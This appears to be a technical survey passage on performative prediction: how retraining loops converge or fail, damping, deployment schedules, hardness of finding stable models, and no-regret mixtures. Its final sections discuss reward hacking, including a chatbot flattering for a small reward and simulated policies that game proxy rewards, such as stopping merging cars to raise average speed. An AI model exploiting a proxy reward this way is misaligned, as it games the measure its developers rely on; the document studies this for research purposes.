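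Conformal prediction assumes that future records come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study what happens when deployment changes that distribution. They ask for prediction sets that contain the true label 90% of the time on the data that a stable model produces. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it limits how much this coverage can change for a fixed rule for constructing the sets. Coverage does not depend on how far the records moved or whether the region they entered was empty.

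Let L be the largest total variation shift in the data distribution per unit change in the model. If a model is within distance d of the stable one and the developer calibrates it on the data that model induces, its coverage on the stable model's data falls short of the target by at most Ld. With L = 0.5, d = 0.04 and a target of 90%, coverage is at least 88%.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that L = 1 is a sharp limit on such guarantees. Their proof uses a case with one kind of applicant, for whom the model predicts a default rate θ under squared error. The best fit is the actual default rate, so each refit moves exactly as far as the data do in total variation. There are two possible environments:

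- The default rate is θ + η, up to a maximum of 1 − η.
- The default rate is θ − η, down to a minimum of η.

Both environments have L = 1. Refitting slowly raises θ to the stable point 1 − η in one and slowly lowers it to η in the other. When η is small, nearly everyone defaults at one stable point and nearly everyone repays at the other, so the only informative set with 90% coverage is {default} at the first and {repay} at the second. But whatever θ the bank deploys, the two default rates differ by at most 2η. If η is small enough compared with 1/n, the bank cannot reliably tell the environments apart from n loans, so it either risks choosing the wrong set or returns both labels.

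If L is 1 or more, no procedure with a fixed amount of data can guarantee both coverage and an informative set in every environment that has a stable point. This is a worst-case result. In the proof, η shrinks as n grows, and in any one of these environments enough data would eventually reveal the answer. A lender that measured L = 1.2 could not promise coverage in advance, but its retraining loop might still converge and its sets might still be valid.

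Below the limit, coverage requires more records as feedback gets stronger. If the default rate is a + Lθ, the stable point is a/(1 − L), so an error in estimating a is multiplied by 1/(1 − L). Halving an estimation error takes four times as many records, so the required number grows like 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times as many at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. In simulations, a line fitted to the required sample sizes gives about 200 records at L = 0 and about 1,300 at L = 0.7. The sharpest matching procedure needs a smooth, strongly convex risk with Lβ/γ below one, so it does not extend the guarantee to neural networks.

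Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate L for a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff. Applicants' scores are fixed, but getting a loan changes the chance of default by λ. If the density of scores is at most B, this limits how many applicants a change in the cutoff affects, and L is λB. With λ = 0.2 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2. If scores bunch up so that the density reaches 6 somewhere, L can be 1.2.

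They also state that L is bounded whenever applicants' best responses change gradually with the model, but this condition limits W₁, not total variation. In the bottom row of the table, total variation is 1 even though every record moves by only 0.01. The claim holds only if the data are also spread out enough for the old and new distributions to overlap, as the noisy applicants' perceptions did.

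The responder with two behaviours from the earlier section on jumps has a total variation sensitivity of at most k/(4τ), however far apart the behaviours are. With k = 1, the sensitivity is below 1 when the temperature τ exceeds 0.25. The convergence theorem required a temperature above 5 in the same example, because W₁ also depends on the distance between the behaviours, which is 10. At a temperature of 1, coverage would therefore change only gradually with the model, but the theorem would not guarantee that refitting ever gets close to the stable point.

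## Slower and damped refitting

Developers who cannot change the responder can still choose how far each refit moves the model and how often to deploy a new version. Damping, which moves the model only part of the way to each new fit, can make refitting converge even when εβ/γ is far above one, but only if the feedback is self-defeating.

### Moving part of the way

Damping replaces the refitted model G(θ) with

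(1 − α)θ + αG(θ)

where α is the fraction of the way that the model moves. Suppose there is one parameter and G is a straight line with slope s. A model at distance d from the stable point refits to a distance sd, so the damped model lands at (1 − α)d + αsd. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by

1 − α(1 − s)

If the slope is −L, this factor is 1 − α(1 + L), which lies between −1 and 1 whenever α is below 2/(1 + L). So for any finite L, a small enough positive α works. If the slope s is above 1, the factor is 1 + α(s − 1), which exceeds 1 for every α between 0 and 1.

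The table shows a case with L = 3, squared-error loss and data at 1 − 3θ. The stable point is 0.25, and refitting converges only if α is below 0.5.

| α | Factor | First five models from θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1, −2, 7, −20, 61 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4, 0.16, 0.304, 0.218, 0.269 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.16, 0.196, 0.218, 0.231 |

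In the earlier runaway example, where the slope is 1.2, damping with α = 0.1 lowers the factor only to 1.02, so the distance from the stable point doubles about every 35 refits instead of every four. To converge, the developer would have to move away from each new fit, which means using a negative α. With α = −5, the model would go from 0 to the stable point at −5 in one refit, but the same α would multiply the distance by 21 in the self-defeating case above.

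Economists know this problem from the cobweb model, in which farmers decide how much to plant based on the last price. A high price leads to a large crop, which brings the price down. The condition for convergence, given in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, is that supply responds less steeply to price than demand does. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, studied a form of damping in which farmers' expected price moves only part of the way towards the latest one.

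Unlike the quadratic penalty discussed earlier, damping does not change the stable points, because the damped model stays put only if G(θ) = θ.

Developers can also damp retraining without averaging parameters, which is useful for neural networks because the average of two good networks may perform badly. If the loss has constant curvature γ, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖² moves the parameters a fraction α = γ/(γ + λ) of the way from the deployed model θₜ to the full refit. A single gradient step of size η moves them a fraction α = ηγ.

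With several parameters, damping may need a smaller α. Suppose the data for the first parameter sit at −3θ₂ and those for the second at 3θ₁. Each damped refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by √((1 − α)² + 9α²), so the refits converge only if α is below 0.2. For linear responses in general, a small enough α works if the real part of every eigenvalue of the response is below 1.

### Why gaming tends to give a negative slope

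When a bank relies on a feature, applicants manipulate it and it becomes less informative, so the next fit relies on it less. Suppose the feature has a variance of 1 and the outcome rises by 4 for each unit of it. If the bank gives the feature a weight of θ, each applicant adds mθ to it, where m is their ability to game. The average amount of gaming only changes the intercept of the fit, but differences between applicants add noise. If m has a variance of 3 and is unrelated to the original feature and to the outcome, the best new weight is

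G(θ) = 4/(1 + 3θ²)

which falls as θ rises from zero. Ordinary refitting from 0 gives 4, 0.08 and 3.92, and soon alternates between about 3.9 and 0.09. The bank relies heavily on the feature, finds it nearly useless, almost ignores it, and then finds it informative again. The steepest slope of G for positive weights is −4.5, so any α below 0.36 leads to the stable weight of 1 from every non-negative start. With α = 0.3, the first three weights are 1.2, 1.07 and 1.02.

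Self-fulfilling predictions give a positive slope, because when a high predicted risk causes more defaults, the next model predicts an even higher risk. A bank can face both kinds of feedback at once, because applicants may game one feature while interest rates affect whether they repay.

### Strong optimizers and true jumps

Damping also works on the earlier responder with two behaviours, A and B, if the feedback is self-defeating. The steepest slope of G there was −5/τ, where τ is the temperature. Suppose B is an exploit and θ is its lead in reward. The table starts from θ = 10 and uses α = 1/(1 + L), half the limit.

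| τ | L | α | Refits until θ is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.038 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0099 | 69 |

Retraining still converges here with a stronger optimizer, but at low temperatures the number of refits grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. At τ = 0.05, the policy uses the exploit almost all the time until the last few refits. Damping stops the swings, but even at the stable point, θ = 0, the policy uses the exploit half the time.

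A true jump has no finite L, so no fixed α makes refitting converge. In the threshold example, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, damping with α = 0.1 leaves the model alternating between 0.474 and 0.526. The loss is then 0.277, compared with an optimum of 0.25 and a loss of 1 without damping, but the outcome still switches between 0 and 1 every round. With a proxy reward, the scores could likewise look almost settled while the policy's behaviour changed completely after each refit.

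If α shrinks like 1/t, where t counts the refits, the swings in θ die out. Refitting this way is an example of no-regret learning, which Farina and Perdomo proved leads to a stable mixture.

### Greedy and lazy deployment

Perdomo and colleagues analysed *repeated gradient descent*, in which the developer takes one gradient step on the current data and then deploys the result. For a step size η of at most 2/(β + γ), they proved convergence if

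ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

This is stricter than the condition for full refitting, ε < γ/β. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, closed the gap. With a suitable step size, each step removes at least a fraction

(γ − εβ)²/(4(1 + ε²)β²)

of the distance to the stable point whenever ε is below γ/β. If β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this guarantees 5% per step, compared with 50% for a full refit.

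They also proved that no choice of positive step sizes can raise the limit on ε. This does not contradict the calculation for damping, because their counterexample puts the data at 1 + εθ, which makes the feedback self-fulfilling. A guarantee based on ε has to cover both kinds of feedback.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules for learning from samples, as developers usually do. *Greedy* deployment releases a new model after every record. *Lazy* deployment takes many gradient steps on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. Both converge if ε is below γ/β. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable point falls like 1/k after k deployments. Under lazy deployment, it falls like 1/kʳ, for any chosen r, if the number of records collected between deployments grows slightly faster than kʳ.

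Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 10,000 records and 10,000 deployments to reach a squared distance of 0.0001. Lazy deployment with r = 2 needs about 100 deployments but roughly a million records.

In simulations where the data had a mean of 10 + εθ, greedy deployment did better when ε was small and lazy deployment did better when it was large. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also tested both methods on the credit simulator, where the worst-case limit on ε, γ/β, is about 0.011. At ε = 100, nearly 9,000 times that limit, lazy deployment came much closer to the stable point than greedy deployment. They found the stable point by running exact refitting until it converged, so the limit was far too strict for these applicants, whose responses were smooth.

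Self-defeating feedback can reverse the advantage of lazy deployment. If the developer takes n gradient steps of size η between deployments and the loss has a curvature of 1, the model moves a fraction α = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ of the way to the new fit. With L = 3 and η = 0.1, the loop converges with six steps (α = 0.47) but diverges with seven (α = 0.52). When the slope is between 0 and 1, as in the simulations with a mean of 10 + εθ, the loop converges fastest if the model moves all the way to each new fit.

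### Populations that react gradually

Responders may need several rounds to adapt. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data. They assume that the new distribution moves by at most ε times the change in the old one plus ε times the change in the model. Ordinary refitting then converges at a linear rate if

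ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

For squared loss, this halves the limit on ε from 1 to ½. In their example, the data move from d to 1 + εd + εθ, so when ε is 0.6, each refit moves the model 1.2 times as far as the one before. A unit change in the model immediately moves the data by only 0.6, but if the bank kept the same model, the response would build up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. The new condition is the same as applying the original one to this eventual response, ε/(1 − ε).

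A population that reacts slowly can also stabilise refitting. Brown and colleagues describe a population in which a share δ of the data adjusts to the current model each round and the rest stays the same. Under squared loss, ordinary refitting then produces the same models as damping with α = δ. A loop with L = 3 therefore converges if less than half the data adjusts each round. If developers train a policy to the optimum after every refit, δ = 1 and the policy adds no damping.

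Brown and colleagues also simulated three groups of borrowers who learned about each new credit model one round apart. The bank either refitted every round or waited three rounds for all the groups to catch up. Waiting took fewer refits at the two lower settings of ε, 1 and 25, but refitting every round took less elapsed time at every setting. At ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the bank refitted every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

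### Reusing earlier data

Developers can also damp a loop by training on data from several past deployments. Under squared loss, averaging the last k data sets makes refitting converge for slopes between −k and 1. Pooling all the data is equivalent to damping with α = 1/t at refit t. With data at 1 − 3θ, pooling gives successive values of θ of 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the last of which is the stable point. Wolf and colleagues pooled preference data this way by keeping the judgements from every round. Pooling still fails to converge at a slope of 1.2, but the distance from the stable point grows only about fourfold in 1,000 refits.

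Too much weight on old data can keep a model from reaching the stable point. *Memory, market stability and the nonlinear cobweb theorem* describes a price-forecasting rule that gives each newer price geometrically less weight. Under this rule, the market converges to a price other than the equilibrium, apart from exceptional cases.

Khorsandi and colleagues prove a smaller benefit that does not depend on the direction of the feedback. In the setting for neural networks from the previous section, averaging the last two data sets raises the limit on √ε M/γ from 1 to about 1.155, as long as no deployment greatly changes how often any kind of record appears. Their proof also covers averages of more data sets, but averaging two gives the best guarantee.

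They also prove a limit on how much reusing data can help under the original theorem's assumptions. For any way of weighting past data sets, there is a problem on which the distance from the stable point shrinks no faster than (εβ/2γ)ᵗ. The factor εβ/2γ is half the one for ordinary refitting. In their example, the data for each parameter depend on that parameter and the one before it. If all parameters start at zero, each refit can move only one more of them away from zero, and no mixture of earlier data contains information about the parameters further along. The same limit holds if the developer also penalises movement away from the deployed model.

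In their credit simulation, using two data sets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by applicants' responses, especially in early rounds. Adding more data sets helped less, and memory use and time per refit grew in proportion to the number of data sets.

### Data that the model does not affect

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, mixing in outside data that the model does not affect lowers the contraction factor. Unlike damping, outside data can stop runaway growth, because they hold the fit near a fixed target, while damping holds it near the last model. In the runaway example, making a quarter of the data outside data was enough, but if those records are fixed at 0, the stable point moves from −5 to 7.5. Outside data cannot remove a jump, because any fraction of an infinite sensitivity is still infinite.

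If the outside source drifts, the stable point moves too. Let αₜ be the share of outside data, not the damping fraction. If this share is constant, the stable point moves in each round by at most

αₜβ/(γ − (1 − αₜ)εβ)

times the drift in the outside data, measured by the earth mover's distance. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a quarter of the data from outside, this is 0.4 times the drift. A simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people showed the resulting trade-off. When the outside data stayed fixed, a larger share brought refitted models closer to the performance of the stable ones. When the outside data changed at random every round, a larger share made them worse.

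### The costs of slow correction

Suppose a reward model gives an exploit too much reward, and an undamped refit would remove all of the excess. With α = 0.1, each refit removes only 10% of the remaining excess, so halving it takes seven refits. The total excess over all rounds is ten times what it would be without damping. A policy that has already learned the exploit can keep using it while the excess shrinks.

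Each refit also takes time. In *When to Retrain* (2026), the old model keeps making predictions while the new one is trained and deployed. If training and deployment together take a week, halving the excess takes seven weeks. Deployments may also be limited. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 36 deployments a year, the 69 refits needed at τ = 0.05 would take almost two years.

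The outcome can also depend on how fast the bank updates relative to its applicants. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that a bank that updates faster than its applicants can become the follower, responding to behaviour they have already chosen. In some settings this is better for both sides. A bank that updates more slowly can lead instead, and the best model for a leader is the performative optimum. Damping alone does not find that model, because each refit still treats the current data as fixed and moves towards a stable point.

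## What can still be guaranteed beyond the bound

Damping works only against self-defeating feedback without true jumps, so a developer whose retraining loop has εβ/γ > 1 may want a more general method. Two results from 2026 show that finding a single stable model can be intractable just past this limit, but that common learning algorithms produce a stable mixture of models whatever the responder does, as long as the loss is convex.

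### The difficulty of finding one stable model

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is slightly above one. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a huge network of one-way paths, in which every point has at most one way in and one way out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the first path has to end somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. That includes computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and researchers know no polynomial-time algorithm for that problem.

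Any fixed-point problem can be turned into a refitting problem just past the limit. Let T be a continuous map from the set of models to itself, and suppose that deploying model θ puts the data at (1 − c)θ + cT(θ) for some small c. Under squared loss, each refit returns exactly this value, so the stable points are the models that T leaves unchanged. If T has sensitivity L, the data have sensitivity at most 1 + cL, which is only slightly above the limit of 1 when c is small.

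A small c makes T harder to detect, so the developer needs a more accurate answer. A model is δ-stable if, based on the slope of the loss on its own data, no other model would lower the loss by more than δ. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a δ-stable model is already hard for values of εβ/γ up to about 1 + 68δ, which is 1.068 when δ = 0.001.

Their proof needs only squared loss and an affine response, in which parameters θ move the data to a + Mθ for a fixed vector a and matrix M. Without limits on the parameters, a developer could find the stable point by solving linear equations. Limits, such as a range of 0 to 1 for each parameter, make the problem hard. Each parameter may end up at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so 20 parameters give about 3.5 billion combinations.

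If the response is affine and the model has d parameters, d + 1 well-chosen deployments are enough to determine a and M, so the obstacle is the calculation, not a lack of data. But if the developer can only choose a model and see what a refit on its data returns, then for some curved responses every method needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with d, even for a rough approximation. Faster computers or algorithms would not change this lower bound.

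Both results describe the worst case over all problems past the limit. The hard instances encode artificial games and fixed-point puzzles, which a trained policy or a population of borrowers may not resemble. With one parameter, bisection quickly finds a stable point of any continuous response. The credit simulation described earlier converged at a sensitivity thousands of times the limit.

Refitting also fails in a narrow range where other methods work. If the data are at −θ, then εβ/γ is 1 and refitting alternates between θ and −θ forever. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the ellipsoid method, which repeatedly shrinks the region that could contain a solution, is fast at this value and very slightly above it.

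### Regret and stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by settling for a mixture. Their argument rests on *regret*. In round t the developer deploys θₜ and observes a record zₜ. After T rounds,

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

The first sum is the loss the developer incurred, and the second is the loss of the best single model in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm makes Regret/T go to zero for every sequence of records, even if an adversary picks each record after seeing θₜ. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is no-regret for convex losses, and so is refitting on all past data if the loss is strongly convex.

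A developer can run a no-regret algorithm and then pick one of its models θ₁, …, θ_T with equal probability. The *gap* of this mixture is its average loss minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that the gap is at most Regret/T in expectation for every distribution map, including those with jumps.

The proof has to relate regret, which depends on the records that happened to arrive, to the gap, which averages over all the records that each model could have produced. For a fixed rival model θ*, the difference ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*) in each round deviates by chance from its average over D(θₜ). The developer chose θₜ before zₜ appeared, so this deviation averages zero given everything that happened earlier. The running total of the deviations is therefore a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Its typical size grows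 only like √T, so it adds an error of order 1/√T to the gap in any one run. To cover all rivals at once, Farina and Perdomo repeat the argument over a fine grid of models. Sensitivity does not appear in the proof because the proof never compares the data of two different models.

The rate depends on the loss. Let s be the loss's steepest slope and w the width of the range of models. After T rounds, gradient descent brings the expected gap below 1.5sw/√T for a convex loss and below s²(1 + log T)/(2γT) for a γ-strongly convex one. With s, w and γ all equal to 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds for the convex loss and about 340 for the strongly convex one. For squared loss and log loss in linear models with d parameters, a more elaborate algorithm achieves a rate of d log T/T without an added penalty. This matters for reward models and credit models because the original convergence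 theorem does not cover plain log loss.

The contrast with the hardness result has a parallel in game theory. A single stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. If all players use no-regret algorithms, they approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and much easier to reach.

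Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem in two directions. If several banks refit their models in the same market, and each uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint deployments is stable for all of them. If the responder has a memory, the deployed models' average loss is still close to that of the best single model on the data that arose. This second result covers policies that are each trained starting from the previous one, which the memoryless distribution map excludes.

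### The threshold example with all past data

In the threshold example, the outcome is 1 only if θ is below one half. Refitting on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 and has an average loss of 1. Since half the outcomes are 1, the constant model ½ would have a loss of ¼ on the same data. An equal mixture of 0 and 1 therefore has a loss ¾ higher than the constant model's, so it is far from stable.

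If the developer refits on all past data instead, each new model is the average of the earlier outcomes. Starting from 0.8, the first eight rounds are:

| Round | Model | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.429 | 1 | 0.327 |

The models approach one half, and the gap falls to 0.158 after 10 rounds, 0.022 after 100 and 0.0027 after 1,000. The gap never reaches zero, because any model that produces the outcome 1 must be below one half.

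The predictions remain poor, because the developer ends up predicting about 50% every time while the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1. The loss is ¼, the same as a forecaster would get by saying 50% about anything. One half is also the performative optimum, so the mixture here is stable and nearly optimal but inaccurate. In other cases a stable mixture can be far from optimal, since it may consist of a single stable model like the one in Miller and colleagues' example.

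None of the models in the mixture is stable by itself. Deploying ½ produces the outcome 0, so a developer who resumed refitting on only the latest data would restart the cycle. Averaging the models does not produce a stable one either, because the average is just below ½ and produces the outcome 1.

In their follow-up paper, Farina and Perdomo prove that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the mean of a mixture is a stable model, provided the mixture meets a slightly stricter condition based on the slope of the loss. The result holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where refitting can cycle.

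### Fewer deployments, and the need for convexity

The same follow-up paper gives a faster way to find a stable mixture. The developer deploys a model near the centre of the region still under consideration, measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data, and discards the part of the region that lies uphill. After enough cuts, the developer calculates the probability of each tried model in the mixture, without further deployments.

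With one parameter, this amounts to bisection. In the threshold example, the first model is ½ and its outcome is 0, so the developer discards everything above ½. The next models are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, all with outcome 1, and the tenth is about 0.499. An equal mixture of the first and tenth models has a gap of about 0.0005, which is smaller than the gap from refitting on all past data for 1,000 rounds.

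In general, the method needs about d log(1/δ) deployments for a gap of δ, up to logarithmic factors, and Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is below roughly 1/d. For d = 1,000 parameters and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 6,900 deployments, compared with 2.25 million under the earlier bound for gradient descent with a convex loss. With a billion parameters and the same δ, it gives about 7 billion, and gradient descent has the better guarantee because its bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The method also needs on the order of 1/δ² records from each deployment, or a million when δ = 0.001, unless the loss is strongly convex.

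All these guarantees require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo show why with an example in which the data point z always equals the deployed model θ, a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (θ − z)². This loss is highest when the model matches the data, so every deployed model has a loss of 1, the maximum. Whatever mixture of models the developer used, either the constant 0 or the constant 1 would have had an average loss at least ¼ lower on the same data.

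The convexity requirement rules out neural reward models that developers train in full, but not those where they refit only a final linear layer on fixed features.

### Policies that change what happens next

Mixtures can also fail when the model is a policy whose deployment changes how one state leads to another, as when a recommender system's suggestions change how users move from one interest to the next. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies this case without the quadratic penalty used in earlier work and distinguishes two kinds of stability.

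A mixture of policies is *globally stable* if no single rival policy would have earned more on average in the environments that the deployed policies brought about. *Local stability* instead adds up what the rival would gain by choosing differently in each state, weighted by how often the deployed policy visited that state, not how often the rival would. It therefore ignores how changing one choice alters which states come next. For a single policy, local stability is the same as being at a stationary point, the condition that Li and Wai used for neural networks.

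Local stability is always achievable. In each state, the policy multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. Mandal proves that after T deployments, with S states, A actions and discount factor λ, the local gap is at most

√(S log A/(2T))/(1 − λ)²

for any environment, however abruptly it reacts. This is slow, though. With 10 states, 4 actions and λ = 0.9, total discounted reward is at most 10, and bringing the gap down to 1 takes about 69,000 deployments.

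Sometimes no mixture is globally stable. Mandal's counterexample, the *survival chain*, has several stages with two actions each. In world A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 sometimes ends the episode in failure. In world B, the roles are reversed. A policy earns reward only after surviving every stage, and the environment puts each deployed policy in the world where it survives less often.

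Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action fails 20% of the time. Any deployed policy survives at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its episodes. A policy that always takes action 1 would survive every episode in world A and 11% in world B, and one that always takes action 2 would do the reverse. Their survival rates average 55% in either world. So whatever mixture the developer deploys, at least one of these two policies would have survived at least 20 percentage points more often in the same environments.

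The developer can still make the local gap arbitrarily small by mixing two policies equally, one that slightly favours action 1 at every stage and one that slightly favours action 2. The two policies lead to different worlds, so at any single stage each action is safe half the time and neither looks better. The missed gain comes from repeating the same action at all ten stages, since whichever action is safe at the first stage is safe at the rest. With only one stage, no action can be repeated, so the two kinds of stability coincide.

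To recover global stability, Mandal assumes a *bounded transition range*. For every state and action, the probabilities of the next state must stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference, whichever policy the developer deploys. (The distance is the sum of the absolute differences.) Sensitivity limits how steeply the environment reacts, whereas this condition limits only how far it can move in total, so jumps are allowed if they are small. A version of the algorithm without the weighting by visits then achieves a global gap of at most

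√(log A/(2T))/(1 − λ)² + λε_P/(1 − λ)³

The second term is an error floor that remains no matter how many times the developer deploys. With λ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, it is 9 out of a maximum reward of 10.

It is less clear how much of this floor is unavoidable. Mandal proves a lower bound of λε_P/(8(1 − λ)), about 0.011 in the same example, but only for a learner with limited data. The proof relies on one special action hidden among many, and a learner with enough data could find it and make the gap as small as desired. The survival chain gives a floor that no amount of data removes, but for short chains that floor shrinks with the square of ε_P.

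This limit would apply to an assistant trained on whole conversations if its users changed how they replied after each new version. It does not apply to the basic loop between a reward model and a policy, where the developers refit the reward model and its loss is a plain average over judged answers.

### Deploying one proxy at a time

Farina and Perdomo illustrate mixtures with the Wisconsin schools, where a district could draw a model at random for each pupil. Each pupil's outcome then reflects the model drawn, as the theorem requires. This requirement fails for a bank if applicants change their features before they apply, because they cannot know which model they will face and so respond to the mixture as a whole. Mandal also assumes, for policies, that the environment reacts to the policy drawn, not to the mixture.

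Developers of a language model usually train a policy against one reward model for a whole run. The mixture is then the record of past reward models, and its stability describes their average performance, not that of the latest one. A mixture can be almost stable even though the judges dislike what every policy in it produces, as happens with the reward model that scored answers only by length. If the developers pool all past judgements, the weight on length shrinks towards zero, as the models did in the threshold example, but an exact optimizer still switches between the longest and the shortest possible answers each time the weight changes sign.

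A large enough KL penalty would prevent these jumps. Developers could also draw a new reward model for each answer during training. The policy would then maximise the average score, in which weights of 0.001 and −0.001 cancel. But the average score is a new proxy, and training on it produces its own data, so the theorem does not guarantee that it is stable.

### Responders that plan across refits

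A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the developer does almost as well on average as the best fixed model on the data that arose, but it doesn't prevent a responder from steering those data. Suppose a group of borrowers repays for 1,000 rounds and then defaults for the next 1,000. A bank refits on all past data and lends whenever the predicted chance of repayment is at least ½. Its prediction falls from 1 to ½ over the second 1,000 rounds, so it keeps lending throughout. Its average squared loss is about ¼, roughly the same as that of the best constant prediction, ½. The bank therefore has almost no regret, although it lent to defaulters for 1,000 rounds. If it had refitted on only the latest round, it would have stopped lending after one round of defaults.

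Game theorists have studied this situation as a contest between a learner and an optimizer who knows how the learner adapts. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, which the optimizer gets by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond as well as possible. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that in some games an optimizer can earn more than this benchmark against popular no-regret algorithms that favour the actions that have done best on average so far. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) reports that in repeated auctions a seller can extract nearly all the value from a buyer who uses such an algorithm.

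If the learner has no *swap regret*, the optimizer's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value, and no other algorithms give this protection. This stricter condition means that, for each action the learner used, replacing it with any other single action in just those rounds would have gained the learner almost nothing. In the threshold example, refitting on all past data does not meet this condition, because replacing ½ with 0 in the rounds that used ½ would have removed the loss in those rounds.

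Finding the best strategy for exploiting a learner may be difficult, as the title of *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) suggests, but a responder can still benefit from a less than optimal one. Standard RLHF gives a policy no direct incentive to plan such a strategy, because each round trains it only to score well under the current reward model. Borrowers and firms that deal with the same lender for years do have that incentive.

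## Experiments on whether exploitation jumps as optimizers improve

Most experiments on reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a proxy, keep the proxy fixed and vary the strength of the optimizer. The sensitivity ε in the convergence theorem instead describes what happens when the proxy changes and the optimizer stays the same. Exploitation can jump in either case without jumping in the other. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gets a reward of 0.001 for flattery, a perfect optimizer and a fairly good one may both flatter, so extra strength changes nothing, but both stop if the reward becomes −0.001. Theoretical work often keeps the proxy fixed too. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a fixed objective leads capable agents to disaster under certain conditions, but note that developers can typically modify objectives.

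The two kinds of experiment measure the same thing in the special case of a KL penalty. There, an exploit's lead in score, g, and the penalty coefficient, τ, affect the trained policy only through the ratio g/τ, so halving τ has the same effect as doubling g. For the earlier exploit that the reference policy uses once in a million answers, the rate rises from 1% to 99% as g/τ doubles from 9.2 to 18.4, whether researchers vary g or τ.

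This equivalence fails if a stronger optimizer has more options. A larger network may start using an exploit because it can now carry it out, and such a change doesn't show how close the scores of the two behaviours are. To measure ε directly, researchers would have to train the same starting policy against two slightly different proxies, compare the outputs, and repeat with stronger optimizers.

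### Sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test of how exploitation changes with capability. They trained policies on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, and others replaced a goal with a similar one or measured it in only part of the environment.

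Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the policy's networks, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger policies earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size, while the proxy reward rose and the behaviour changed. They call these shifts phase transitions, and found three in traffic control and one in the COVID-19 simulation.

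In one traffic task, the policy controls cars trying to merge onto a highway. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller policies merge and slow the other cars slightly. Larger policies stop their own cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises, but the average commute gets longer because the stopped cars never arrive.

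Pan and colleagues tried three other measures of capability, each in a single environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Letting a traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID-19 testing, which made the policy's observations less noisy, lowered the true reward slightly. The evidence for sudden shifts therefore comes mainly from the experiments that varied network size.

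Even those shifts may not imply high sensitivity. The proxy reward rose at the threshold, which suggests that stopping the cars scored clearly higher than merging. If so, a slight change in the proxy would not make a large policy merge again. Researchers could test this by gradually adding commute time to the proxy and recording when and how abruptly the policy switches back.

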